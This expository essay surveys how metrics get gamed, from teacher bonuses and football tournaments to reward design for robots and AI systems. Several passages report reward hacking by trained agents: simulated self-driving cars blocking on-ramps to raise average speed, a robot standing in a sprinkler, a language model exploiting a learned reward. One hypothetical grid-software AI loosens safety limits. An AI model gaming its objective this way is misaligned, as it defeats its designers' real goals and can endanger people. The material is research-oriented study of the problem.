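A proxy that can be hacked will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and programs trained on them went wrong in five. They suggest that later definitions might ignore small losses, or weight each reversal by how likely somebody is to run into it. Their results cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

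The definition is lenient in ignoring ties, though, so an unhackable proxy can still reward pointless activity. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, for example, but a robot can game it by switching from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic, which raises its score without making the house any cleaner.

### What an extra action costs

An employer needs to know more than whether a reversal is possible, because a metric with some flaws may still be worth using, perhaps with a smaller bonus. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) studies this problem by modeling a job with several tasks and examining how a performance measure's distortion and risk affect its value in an incentive contract. A small model of this kind, without risk, is enough to show what happens when a new action becomes available.

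A worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several actions. One unit of effort on action i adds fᵢ to the goal and gᵢ to the measure. The burden on the worker is half the sum of the squared efforts on each action, so each further unit on the same action is more tiring than the last. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for every point on the measure.

Another unit of effort on action i earns the worker b × gᵢ and, if she is already putting in aᵢ, costs her aᵢ. She therefore stops at aᵢ = b × gᵢ. Write f·g for the sum of all the products fᵢ × gᵢ, and g·g for the sum of the squares of gᵢ. The surplus, which is the value of the work to the employer minus its cost to the worker, is then

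b × (f·g) − ½ × b² × (g·g).

Pay does not appear because it only moves money from one of them to the other. The surplus is greatest when its slope with respect to b is zero, which gives

best b = (f·g) / (g·g), with a surplus of (f·g)² / (2 × g·g).

Suppose a school pays a teacher according to her pupils' marks. She can teach tested or untested material. The school values both equally, so f = (1, 1), but only teaching tested material raises marks, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus is 1. She then puts one unit of effort into the tested material and none into the rest, for a surplus of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the school could pay for learning directly, she would put one unit into each and the surplus would be 1.

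This metric is already hackable, because one unit of effort on tested material produces higher marks than two units on untested material but contributes less to the goal. The school is still better off with the bonus, since a teacher paid only a salary would make no effort in this model.

Now suppose somebody leaks the test. The teacher can drill her pupils in the answers, as the contractors in Texarkana did, and each unit of drilling adds 2 to the marks and nothing to what the school values. The effects become f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 2). If the school keeps the bonus at 1, the teacher puts one unit of effort into the tested material and two into drilling. Marks rise from 1 to 5, but the pupils learn no more than before. The teacher's effort now costs 2.5, so the surplus is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the school would have done better to pay no bonus.

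The best bonus is now 0.2, and the surplus is 0.1. With that bonus, the teacher puts 0.2 units of effort into the tested material and 0.4 into drilling. The marks come to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, the same as before the leak, so a head teacher who looked only at the marks would not see that useful teaching had fallen by four fifths.

The damage depends on how effective the new action is.

| Marks gained per unit of drilling | Surplus if the bonus stays at 1 | Best bonus | Surplus at the best bonus |
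| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The school could guard the test or improve it. If it stops the drilling and leaves the test as it was, the surplus returns to 0.5. If it doesn't stop the drilling but rewrites the test to cover all the material equally, then g = (1, 1, 2), the best bonus is 1/3 and the surplus is 0.33. Doing both gives a surplus of 1. With these numbers, guarding the test is the better single step, but which step is better depends on how much drilling raises marks. If drilling added only 0.5 to the marks per unit of effort, rewriting the test would give a surplus of 0.89, while stopping the drilling would still give 0.5.

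The model favors the metric by treating the effort of each action separately, so drilling tires the teacher without taking time away from her lessons. In a school with a fixed timetable, an hour of drilling would replace an hour of something else, and learning could fall even if the bonus stayed the same.

If marks depend partly on luck, the school would have another reason to be cautious about a larger bonus. The bonus would make the teacher's income less predictable, and a teacher who dislikes uncertainty will want a higher salary to compensate.

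### The ability to find new actions

In the school example, a leak made the new action possible. Often the action was possible all along, but nobody had been able to find it or carry it out. Two people with the same job description can have very different options in practice, so a metric that works for one may fail for the other.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines this for AI systems that pursue a fixed proxy. One example is a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid and whose proxy is based partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A clumsy program could do little harm because the engineers would reject its changes, but a very able one might loosen the limits, which would reduce shutdowns but greatly increase the danger of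 a serious blackout.

An example with made-up numbers shows how more ability can first help and then hurt. Suppose there are 1,001 policies that nobody can tell apart in advance. Of these, 500 are good and score 1 on both the proxy and the goal, 500 are useless and score 0 on both, and one is a loophole that scores 3 on the proxy and −1 on the goal. An agent (whoever chooses the policy) picks each one with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). When λ = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as λ increases, it more reliably picks policies with high proxy scores.

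| λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average result on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 85% | −0.71 |
| No limit | 100% | −1 |

At first, greater ability mostly helps the agent avoid useless policies, because there are so many of them. The loophole matters little until the agent can find one policy among a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result about limited agents that they call Goldilocks' Law. It assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts with an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the goal, and it incurs a penalty for departing from that mixture. The result also assumes some chance that these starting policies are not all equally good. Under these conditions, however little information about the goal the designer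 can convey, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount, and some λ above zero, for which the agent does better than any policy chosen in ignorance.

The result shows only that some such proxy exists, not that a given proxy will help. The proxy in the proof is the true goal, scaled down, with random noise added. This noise is as likely to push the agent towards good policies as towards bad ones, so even a weak signal is enough to favour the good ones. Real metrics tend to have systematic flaws instead. The same calculation still suggests that a flawed metric will help a little at very low λ, provided that on average it correlates positively with the goal among the starting policies, but it does not show how far an employer can safely raise λ beyond that.

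The result about unlimited agents needs stronger assumptions. The agent knows the environment completely and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The designer must fix the proxy before knowing which environment the agent will face. The goal depends only on outcomes, and each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, regardless of which outcomes the agent can bring about. Finally, an agent that competently pursues an unrelated goal must produce much worse results than one that acts in ignorance. The last assumption is plausible for some machines. An untrained robot would probably fall over and lie there, while an extremely capable one with an arbitrary goal might do great damage.

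Under these assumptions, the agent's expected result can reach a chosen safety threshold only if the proxy contains at least D / p bits of information about the goal. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows with the gap between the threshold and what the agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. The threshold can be as high as the result of the best policy chosen in ignorance. With that threshold, a designer who provides less than D / p bits would have been better off with an agent that knew nothing. Where the conditions of both theorems hold, a proxy can therefore improve a limited agent's result and worsen an unlimited agent's.

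So much information is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the designer has checked a thousand good outcomes and ranked them at the top, but each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that the agent can reach any of them is about 0.1 per cent. Otherwise, the agent picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, and the designer has given it no information about that outcome.

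With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01 for the unrelated goal, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, roughly as much as the plain text of a short novel, which is feasible. The amount could be far larger in Marklund and colleagues' software example. They guess that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

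The most doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, because the agent could then learn nothing about the value of one outcome from a judgement about another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version of their result in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything within a group has the same value. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this may be no greater than the chance of reaching a single outcome, but that argument depends on the outcomes in a group being either all attainable or all out of reach.

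The opposite assumption is that each outcome is attainable independently of the others. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time. If no group is easier to reach than that, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, so the amount a designer must specify depends heavily on how far one judgement also applies to the other things a capable agent might do.

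## Contests that count towards a larger contest

A footballer can kick the ball into his own net at any time, but he has no reason to if all that matters is which team scores more goals. The score is a good measure for that purpose, and a team cannot improve its result by playing badly. But tournaments also use scores to decide which teams reach the next round and whom they play there. A team may then gain by losing, drawing or conceding a goal, even though the players have the same options as before.

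### An own goal worth scoring

In January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup. Puerto Rico, the third team, had already played both its matches, and only the top team would go through. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) gives the standings before the match.

| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
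| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A win would bring Barbados level on points, so goal difference would decide the group. If Barbados won by one goal, it would finish on 0 and Grenada on +1. If it won by two, it would finish on +1 and Grenada on 0. Barbados therefore needed to win by at least two goals.

The organisers had also ruled that no match could end in a draw. If the teams were level after 90 minutes, they would play up to 30 minutes of extra time, and the first goal would end the match and count as two. Grenada's goal difference was +2 because it had beaten Puerto Rico with one of these extra-time goals.

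Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada scored. At 2–1, Grenada would go through. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without success, and then one of its defenders deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2. If the score stayed level, the match would go to extra time, where one goal would be enough for Barbados to go through.

Some invented scoring rates show why this made sense. Suppose each team scores at a steady rate, averaging 1.5 goals per 90 minutes. Barbados would have had about a 5 per cent chance of scoring the third goal it needed in the last three minutes, but about a 32 per cent chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time.

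The Grenadian players soon worked out that a goal in either net would put them through, since they could lose by one goal and still qualify. They headed for their own goal, and the Barbadians split up to defend both ends. The score stayed at 2–2, Barbados scored in the 94th minute, and the match ended 4–2. FIFA, which governs world football, did not punish Barbados, because the team had pursued the best outcome available under the rules.

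The own goal helped Barbados only because two rules applied together. If a goal in extra time had counted once, Barbados could have won only 3–2, which would have sent Grenada through. If Barbados had needed only to win, it would have protected its 2–1 lead. Kendall and Lenten say that the double goal came into play in five matches and backfired spectacularly in this one. They suggest that organisers work through close matches in advance, perhaps by simulation. That would probably have exposed this problem, since it is not unusual for a team that needs a two-goal win to lead by one.

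### Losing to get a better opponent

Four pairs tried to lose matches in the women's doubles badminton at the 2012 Olympics. The tournament had four groups of four pairs, and the top two in each group went on to the quarter-finals. On the morning of 31 July, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China lost to a Danish pair and finished second in Group D.

That evening, another Chinese pair, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, met Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea in Group A. Both pairs had won their first two matches and had already qualified, so the match would decide only their order in the group. The winners would enter the same half of the draw as Tian and Zhao and might meet them in the semi-final, while the losers could not meet them before the final. Losing would therefore keep an all-Chinese final possible for Wang and Yu, and would let the Koreans put off a match against a very strong pair.

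Players on both sides hit routine shots long and served into the net, and no rally in the first game lasted more than four shots. The Koreans won. Later that evening, a second Korean pair and an Indonesian pair did much the same in Group C. Both pairs had also already qualified, and the winners would have to play Wang and Yu in the quarter-final. The Korean head coach said his players had copied the Chinese.

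The next day the Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs. It found them guilty of "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and of conduct "clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport". Some commentators objected that the players had been doing their best to win the tournament. That is probably true, but the rule refers to a match. It tells players to treat each match as if nothing depended on it except who wins, which is the condition under which the score is a good measure. (Barbados had no such rule to answer to, though FIFA later fined two other teams for offending against the unwritten "spirit of the game".)

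Pairs who had finished lower in the two groups took the vacant places. Two of them, from Russia and Canada, had lost to both of the disqualified pairs in their group, and they went on to play for the bronze medal. For the next Olympics, the organisers added a second draw after the group matches to decide where the second-placed pairs went, so that a pair could no longer choose its opponents by losing deliberately.

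Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proves an impossibility theorem about formats like this one. In a round-robin, everyone in a group plays everyone else, and Pauly considers tournaments in which the top two from each group go through. Suppose there are two groups, and the winner of each plays the runner-up of the other. This usually rewards the winner, but if the best team in the other group finishes second, the winner has to face it. The organisers could give first and second place equally good opponents, but then nobody would have a reason to try to finish first.

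Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, studies tournaments with several stages. Players in the model want to reach the highest stage they can and don't mind exerting effort, so nobody loses a match just to save effort. Vong wants full effort to be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to hold back, and he wants the ranking of qualifiers to be immune to manipulation in every equilibrium. This is possible only if a single player qualifies from each group.

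The reason is roughly that when two players go through, a player who is sure of one place can influence who gets the other. Suppose A has already qualified, B would be a dangerous opponent in the next round, and C would be a weak one. If A's last match is against C, A may be able to send C through at B's expense by losing. If only the group winner goes through, A can't do this without giving up A's own place.

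*A paradox of tournament seeding* (2020) describes a similar manoeuvre, but the reward is a better seeding. Organisers often use past results to seed the teams that qualify, so that the best ones avoid each other in the next draw. A team that has already qualified may lose to a lower-rated opponent on purpose, so that the opponent qualifies instead of a higher-rated team. With one fewer highly rated team in the draw, the team that lost may then be seeded higher.

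However, letting only group winners through can eliminate a strong pair. Tian and Zhao, whose second place in Group D set off the affair, went on to win the gold medal. Under Vong's condition, they would have been out after the group stage.

### When only a loser can qualify

An easier draw improved the badminton pairs' chances of a medal but did not guarantee one. In other tournaments, a team can be certain to qualify if it loses and certain to be eliminated if it wins.

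In *Winning by Losing*, Dagaev and Sonin (2013) illustrate this with four teams, A, B, C and D, which play each other in two round-robin tournaments. The winner of each gets a place in the Champions League, the main European competition for clubs. If the same team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in the first tournament. Suppose A has won the first tournament and B has come second. In the second tournament, only A and C can still finish first, and B's last match is against A. If B wins, C wins the second tournament and B gets no place, but if B loses, A wins both and the spare place goes to B.

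B cannot win the second tournament, but it can decide who does, and it can free a place for itself by helping a team that already has one. Dagaev and Sonin generalize this reasoning. They assume that the ranking in each tournament is monotonic, which roughly means that better results never lower a team's rank, and that a team that earns two places can use only one. If at least two round-robins each award a place, there is then some combination of results in which a team can gain by losing. The same holds for a round-robin and a knockout cup, unless a vacant place always goes to the next team in the round-robin. Such systems are common around the world, and Dagaev and Sonin (2018) call them "generically incentive incompatible" in the journal version of *Winning by Losing*.

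This nearly mattered in Russia in May 2012. The top two teams in the league would enter the Champions League, and the next three would enter the less valuable Europa League. The winner of the national cup would also enter the Europa League. If the cup winner had finished in the top two of the league, its Europa League place would go to the losing cup finalist. If it had finished third to fifth, the place would go to the team that came sixth.

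Lokomotiv Moscow had a league match left against Spartak Moscow, and Dynamo Moscow was about to play Rubin in the cup final. Dagaev and Sonin suppose that Dynamo wins the cup and its last league match, and that Rubin draws its last league match.

| | Lokomotiv beats Spartak | Lokomotiv loses to Spartak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lokomotiv's points and league place | 69, sixth | 66, sixth |
| Second in the league | Dynamo | Spartak |
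| League place of the cup winner, Dynamo | Second | Third |
| Who gets the last Europa League place | Rubin, as losing finalist | Lokomotiv, as sixth in the league |

Lokomotiv finishes sixth either way but gets into Europe only if it loses to Spartak. The situation did not arise, because Rubin won the cup. If the spare place had always gone to the sixth team in the league, Lokomotiv would have qualified whatever its result against Spartak.

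According to *UEFA Champions League entry is incentive incompatible again from the 2024/25 season* (2024), entry to the Europa League had this flaw until the 2014/15 season, and a similar flaw has returned to the Champions League.

Dagaev and Sonin also remark that in a single tournament, under any reasonable ranking rule, a team cannot do better by losing than by winning. Losing can help when one tournament's results affect places in another. Their remark is only about places, but a player may also care how much effort it takes to win one. Krumer, Megidish and Sela study a single round-robin with four equally able players and two identical prizes. In their model, each player's effort in a match reduces his payoff, whether he wins or loses. Depending on the first-round results, a player may maximise his expected payoff by losing in the second round.

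### Comparing teams from different groups

A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting or deliberately doing worse. In *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems*, Csató (2018) works out when qualifying competitions that rank teams from different groups against each other are strategy-proof.

The European qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup had nine groups of six. The nine winners qualified, and eight of the nine runners-up went on to play-offs. To rank the runners-up, the organisers ignored each runner-up's two matches against the bottom team in its group. This rule makes sense when some groups are smaller than others, as one was in the qualifiers for 2014, but the 2018 groups were all the same size.

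Csató starts with the real results with two rounds left and adds invented results for Bulgaria's group. In his scenario, Bulgaria's last match is away to Luxembourg.

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulgaria's points and place in the group | 18, second | 16, second |
| Bottom of the group | Luxembourg | Belarus |
| Points without the matches against the bottom team | 12 | 13 |
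| Place among the nine runners-up | Ninth, eliminated | Fifth, through to the play-offs |

By drawing instead of winning, Bulgaria gives up two points but moves Luxembourg out of last place. The organisers then ignore the three points Bulgaria won against Belarus, rather than the six it would have won against Luxembourg. The scenario also requires Bulgaria to beat France 8–0 and Belarus to beat the Netherlands 7–0, so it proves only that the rules allowed such a case.

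Csató's theorems rest on three assumptions. A team with more points must rank higher, both within a group and in the comparison between groups. A higher rank must never lead to a worse outcome. And the comparison must use the same number of matches for every team. Such a system is strategy-proof if the organisers fix in advance which of a team's matches will count. It is also strategy-proof if the choice depends only on the final order of the group, provided that the organisers count all or none of a team's matches against teams ranked above it, and all or none of those against teams ranked below it. If they count only some of the matches on either side, some results would let a team gain by doing worse.

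The proof depends on what a team can change by playing badly. A team that lets a lower-placed team overtake it loses a place itself, but it can sometimes reverse the order of two teams that both stay below it, as Bulgaria does with Luxembourg and Belarus. This can help the team only if the organisers count the matches against one of those two and ignore the matches against the other. When a team cannot change which matches count, playing badly can only lower its total.

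Csató uses these theorems to identify nine real qualifying competitions that were open to manipulation. One of his remedies is for the organisers to name in advance the opponents whose matches they will ignore. Bulgaria could then have beaten Luxembourg without affecting which results counted.

*Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) sets out to calculate how likely it is that teams can exploit such flaws in the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup. It also points out that researchers have largely neglected what organisers might have to give up to make a tournament strategy-proof. It may not be worth giving up much to remove a flaw that matters only if a team beats France 8–0.

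### The 2026 World Cup

Strategy-proofness in Csató's sense covers one team acting alone, so it does not rule out cooperation between two teams that want the same result. At the 1982 World Cup, Algeria played its last match the day before West Germany met Austria. Both teams therefore knew that they would go through, at Algeria's expense, if West Germany won by one or two goals. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither side made much effort to score in the remaining 80.

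FIFA responded by starting the last two matches in each World Cup group at the same time. Kendall and Lenten think this mostly solved the problem. But at the 2004 European Championship, Sweden and Denmark knew before kick-off that a 2–2 draw would put both of them through, whatever Italy did in the other match. They drew 2–2 and denied any collusion.

FIFA first planned to play the 2026 World Cup in 16 groups of three. One team in each group would have sat out the last match, recreating the conditions of 1982. *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* (2026) suggests that research on this risk probably helped persuade FIFA to change the format. FIFA settled on 12 groups of four, from which the top two teams in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advance.

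FIFA counts all three of a team's group matches when it ranks the third-placed teams. If Csató's reasoning carries over to groups whose teams meet only once, no team could have turned elimination into qualification by playing worse. But *A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup* (2026) points out that the number of goals an already eliminated fourth-placed team concedes can decide whether the third-placed team in its group advances. In its simulations, third-placed teams with 3 points advanced 67.4 per cent of the time, and those with 4 or more almost always did. A few extra goals against a team that has stopped trying could therefore matter a good deal to a team on 3 points.

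*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (2026) cites another simulation, in which uncompetitive final group games nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2026 formats, mainly because some third-placed teams could advance and ties were broken by results between the tied teams. Neither simulation is evidence of how teams actually played in 2026.

### Judges on a panel

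The use of a result matters in the same way when people report a number instead of playing for one. Suppose three judges mark a performance from 0 to 10. They think it deserves 4, 6 and 9, and each wants the panel's score to be as close as possible to his own view. (The example is an illustration.)

If the panel takes the mean, honest marks give a score of 6.33. The third judge gains by exaggerating his mark to 10, which raises the score to 6.67. The first judge can reply by reporting 0, and the second can then bring the score back to 6 by reporting 8. With marks of 0, 8 and 10, no judge can do better by changing only his own mark. The final score is sensible, although no judge has reported the mark he believes.

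If the panel takes the median (the middle mark), honest marks give a score of 6. The third judge gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median is still 6. He can change it only by reporting less than 6, which moves it further from the 9 he wants. The first judge can change it only by reporting more than 6, which moves it further from the 4 he wants. The second judge already has the score he wants.

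This argument relies on an assumption about what the judges want. Suppose the first judge still likes 4 best but would rather see a 9 than a 6. If he reports 10, the marks are 10, 6 and 9, and the median rises from 6 to 9. He now gains by lying, although the formula and the other two judges' marks are unchanged.

The judge might have such preferences because of what the score counts towards. Suppose a competitor who scores 4 stays in the lowest of three divisions, one who scores 6 joins the middle division, and one who scores 9 joins the top. If the judge coaches somebody in the middle division, he may be happy to see a strong rival go to either of the others.

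The median is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each judge has a favourite score and likes other scores less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategy-proof for such preferences, among those that use only the judges' favourite scores and treat all judges alike. They are all medians, some of which include fixed extra marks alongside the judges' own.

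A cleverer formula would still need some such restriction. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Csató cites as a foundation for this kind of research, concerns voting rules with more than two possible outcomes. If voters may have any preferences, every such rule gives some voter a reason to vote insincerely in some situation, unless it always follows the wishes of one voter. A procedure is therefore strategy-proof only relative to a range of preferences, much as Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable only relative to a set of policies.

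For a football team, a bigger win is normally at least as good as a smaller one, and any win is better than a draw. With three minutes left against Barbados, Grenada's preferences were more like those of the judge with a pupil in the middle division. Grenada would have gone through with either a one-goal win or a one-goal defeat, and most needed to avoid a draw.

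## Measures used outside the conditions they were chosen for

The rule that led Barbados to score an own goal came into play in four other matches without comparable trouble. The people who wrote it probably pictured matches like those. Anyone who chooses a measure expects certain conditions and behavior, and the measure can fail when either changes, even if its formula stays the same.

Suppose a delivery firm in a flat city judges its drivers by the fuel they use per parcel. If the firm expands into a hilly district, the drivers there will look wasteful because the conditions have changed. If those drivers then start leaving the steepest streets to one another, their behaviour has changed too.

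### A stated reward as evidence

An engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so she tests it on those and writes a reward that makes it behave well there. If the robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, it may drive in if it takes the reward literally.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about the goal, and interpret that evidence in light of the setting where the designer wrote it. The paper compares this to how people understand language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

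To draw such inferences, the robot needs a model of how designers choose rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(proxy, given the goal and the training setting) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, judged by the goal, of what the robot would do in the training setting if it pursued that proxy. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β = 0, she picks one at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks one that works as well as possible in training. The probabilities must add up to 1 across all the proxies she might have written. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each goal, given the proxy.

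As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the training setting has a shortcut across the grass that saves 2, and the true penalty for crossing the grass is either 5 or 0. Alice can write either penalty into the reward, and β = 1.

If the true penalty for crossing the grass is 5, writing 5 sends the robot the long way round, for a loss of 2, and writing 0 sends it over the grass, for a loss of 5. Alice therefore writes 5 with a probability of e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−5)), or 0.95. If the true penalty is 0, writing 5 causes a needless detour that loses 2, while writing 0 loses nothing, so she writes 5 with a probability of only 0.12. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for the two cases and finds a penalty of 5 in its reward should therefore put the probability that the grass matters at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 0.89.

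The robot can't learn anything of this kind about lava. Training contained no lava, so a penalty for it would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. Alice was therefore equally likely to leave lava out of the reward whether it does 10 units of harm or none. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, they still are. A short cut through lava that saves 2 then has an expected value of 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so the robot should go round. A robot that took the reward literally would value the short cut at +2.

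This result depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If it had put the chance that lava is harmful below 20 per cent, it would have taken the short cut, and no evidence from a lava-free training setting could have corrected it. The possible goals it considered must also have included one in which lava is harmful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule than expected value. Their robot draws a sample of goals that fit the evidence, then looks for the route with the best worst-case result across those goals. In the example, if the sample includes a goal under which lava is harmful, the short cut's worst result is −8, and the robot avoids it however small the chance of harm. The drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

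The cautious rule also needs a point of comparison. If designers set the value of one option to zero under every goal, the robot will choose that option unless the alternative is better under all of them. In an early trial, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with what the robot would typically have encountered in training. This comparison makes the robot prefer familiar surroundings when it is unsure.

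### What happened in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps had the same ratio of dirt to grass, but 5 per cent of their cells were lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could tell all the terrains apart and only had to work out that its reward gave no information about lava. A second version was closer to gaming. The robot had two sensors, and in training both identified every terrain correctly. A reward based on either sensor worked equally well there, so nothing in training showed which one Alice should have used. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A literal robot might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The cautious robot went to the target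 that both sensors recognized. It reliably avoided lava in both versions.

The harder versions gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell, with no label for lava. In one, Alice used examples of dirt, grass and target to fit a formula that turned these numbers into rewards. The method worked about as well as before. In the other, she first trained a classifier to sort every cell into one of those three types, then assigned a reward to each type. This version was much harder for all the robots, because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target.

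These are small artificial worlds in which the robot knows exactly what the training setting was like and rewards are simple weighted sums. The model also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but real designers may be consistently biased in one direction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object to a different assumption, that the stated reward already produces nearly the best behaviour. If Alice's robot was doing badly even on grass and dirt, its reward would be poor evidence of what she wanted. They instead ask people to compare the robot's behaviour with that of a safer policy, and use the answers to correct the reward. Where those answers conflict with the original reward, their method tends to lower the score of the bad behaviour without changing the score of the good behaviour.

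Designers can also provide better evidence of what they want by writing a separate reward for each training environment, instead of one that has to work in all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested this in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, using a program that combined the rewards by treating each as evidence from its own setting. In studies with grid maps and a robot arm, people took 51 per cent less time on average than when they wrote a single reward. In new environments, the combined reward's shortfall from the best possible result was also 70 per cent smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. The participants did not have to decide what they wanted, though. In the grid study, the researchers showed them the correct route and asked for a reward that would produce it.

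Inverse reward design solves the problem of a robot not knowing what its designer wants. Alice's robot has no interests of its own and would do what she wants if it knew what that was. But the contractors in Texarkana presumably knew that the schools wanted pupils to learn. Understanding the agreement better would not have stopped them, because the schools paid them for scores.

### A proxy that works for ordinary behaviour

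*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that a designer has in mind. It might be how people drive now, or what a program did before training on the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the goal, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. The reward and the goal can differ by any amount outside those situations and actions.

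The proxy is hackable if some policy π that scores as high as possible on it does worse on the goal than the base policy:

J_goal(π) < J_goal(π_base).

The first condition excludes rewards that nobody would sensibly have chosen, such as the goal with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it is still better than what people had before.

Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people usually do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the self-driving cars on the ramps stood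 still.

To see why this raises the average, suppose 100 cars usually travel at 60 kilometres per hour. If 20 of them are stuck on the ramps and the other 80 can now travel at 100, the average speed of all 100 cars rises to 80. Although the 20 stuck cars never complete their journeys, the other 80 each save 12 minutes on a 30-kilometre trip.

Average speed was a good guide because drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes use of this. If all gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

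gain on the goal ≥ (gain on the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how far the situations and actions under the new policy depart from those under the base policy. The ratio for each is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1.

Suppose r = 0.8. If a new policy doubles the share of time that cars spend on some manoeuvre from 10 to 20 per cent, and otherwise divides their time as before, χ² is 0.11, and the goal must improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the policy instead raises the share of time that cars spend stopped on a ramp from 0.1 to 50 per cent, χ² is about 249, and the proxy would have to rise by about 9.5 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. If the base policy never includes some behaviour, the bound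 gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

This suggests training a program on the proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in the traffic simulator and on four other tasks:

- setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy ignores some political costs
- giving insulin to simulated diabetics, where the proxy puts the price of insulin first
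- training a language model on a learned estimate of what people like
- watering tomatoes on a small grid, where the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks wet

The table gives the median score on the goal. Higher is better, and scores in different rows are not comparable.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar situations | Trained on the goal |
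| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy, while adding the penalty gave better ones. But in the pandemic case, the penalised program achieved only about a ninth of the possible gain. Staying close to ordinary behaviour prevents disasters but also rules out some real improvements.

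The insulin task shows why it matters to compare situations as well as actions. If a program gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, each decision is almost normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. In this task, a penalty based only on how unusual the actions were did not improve on the base policy.

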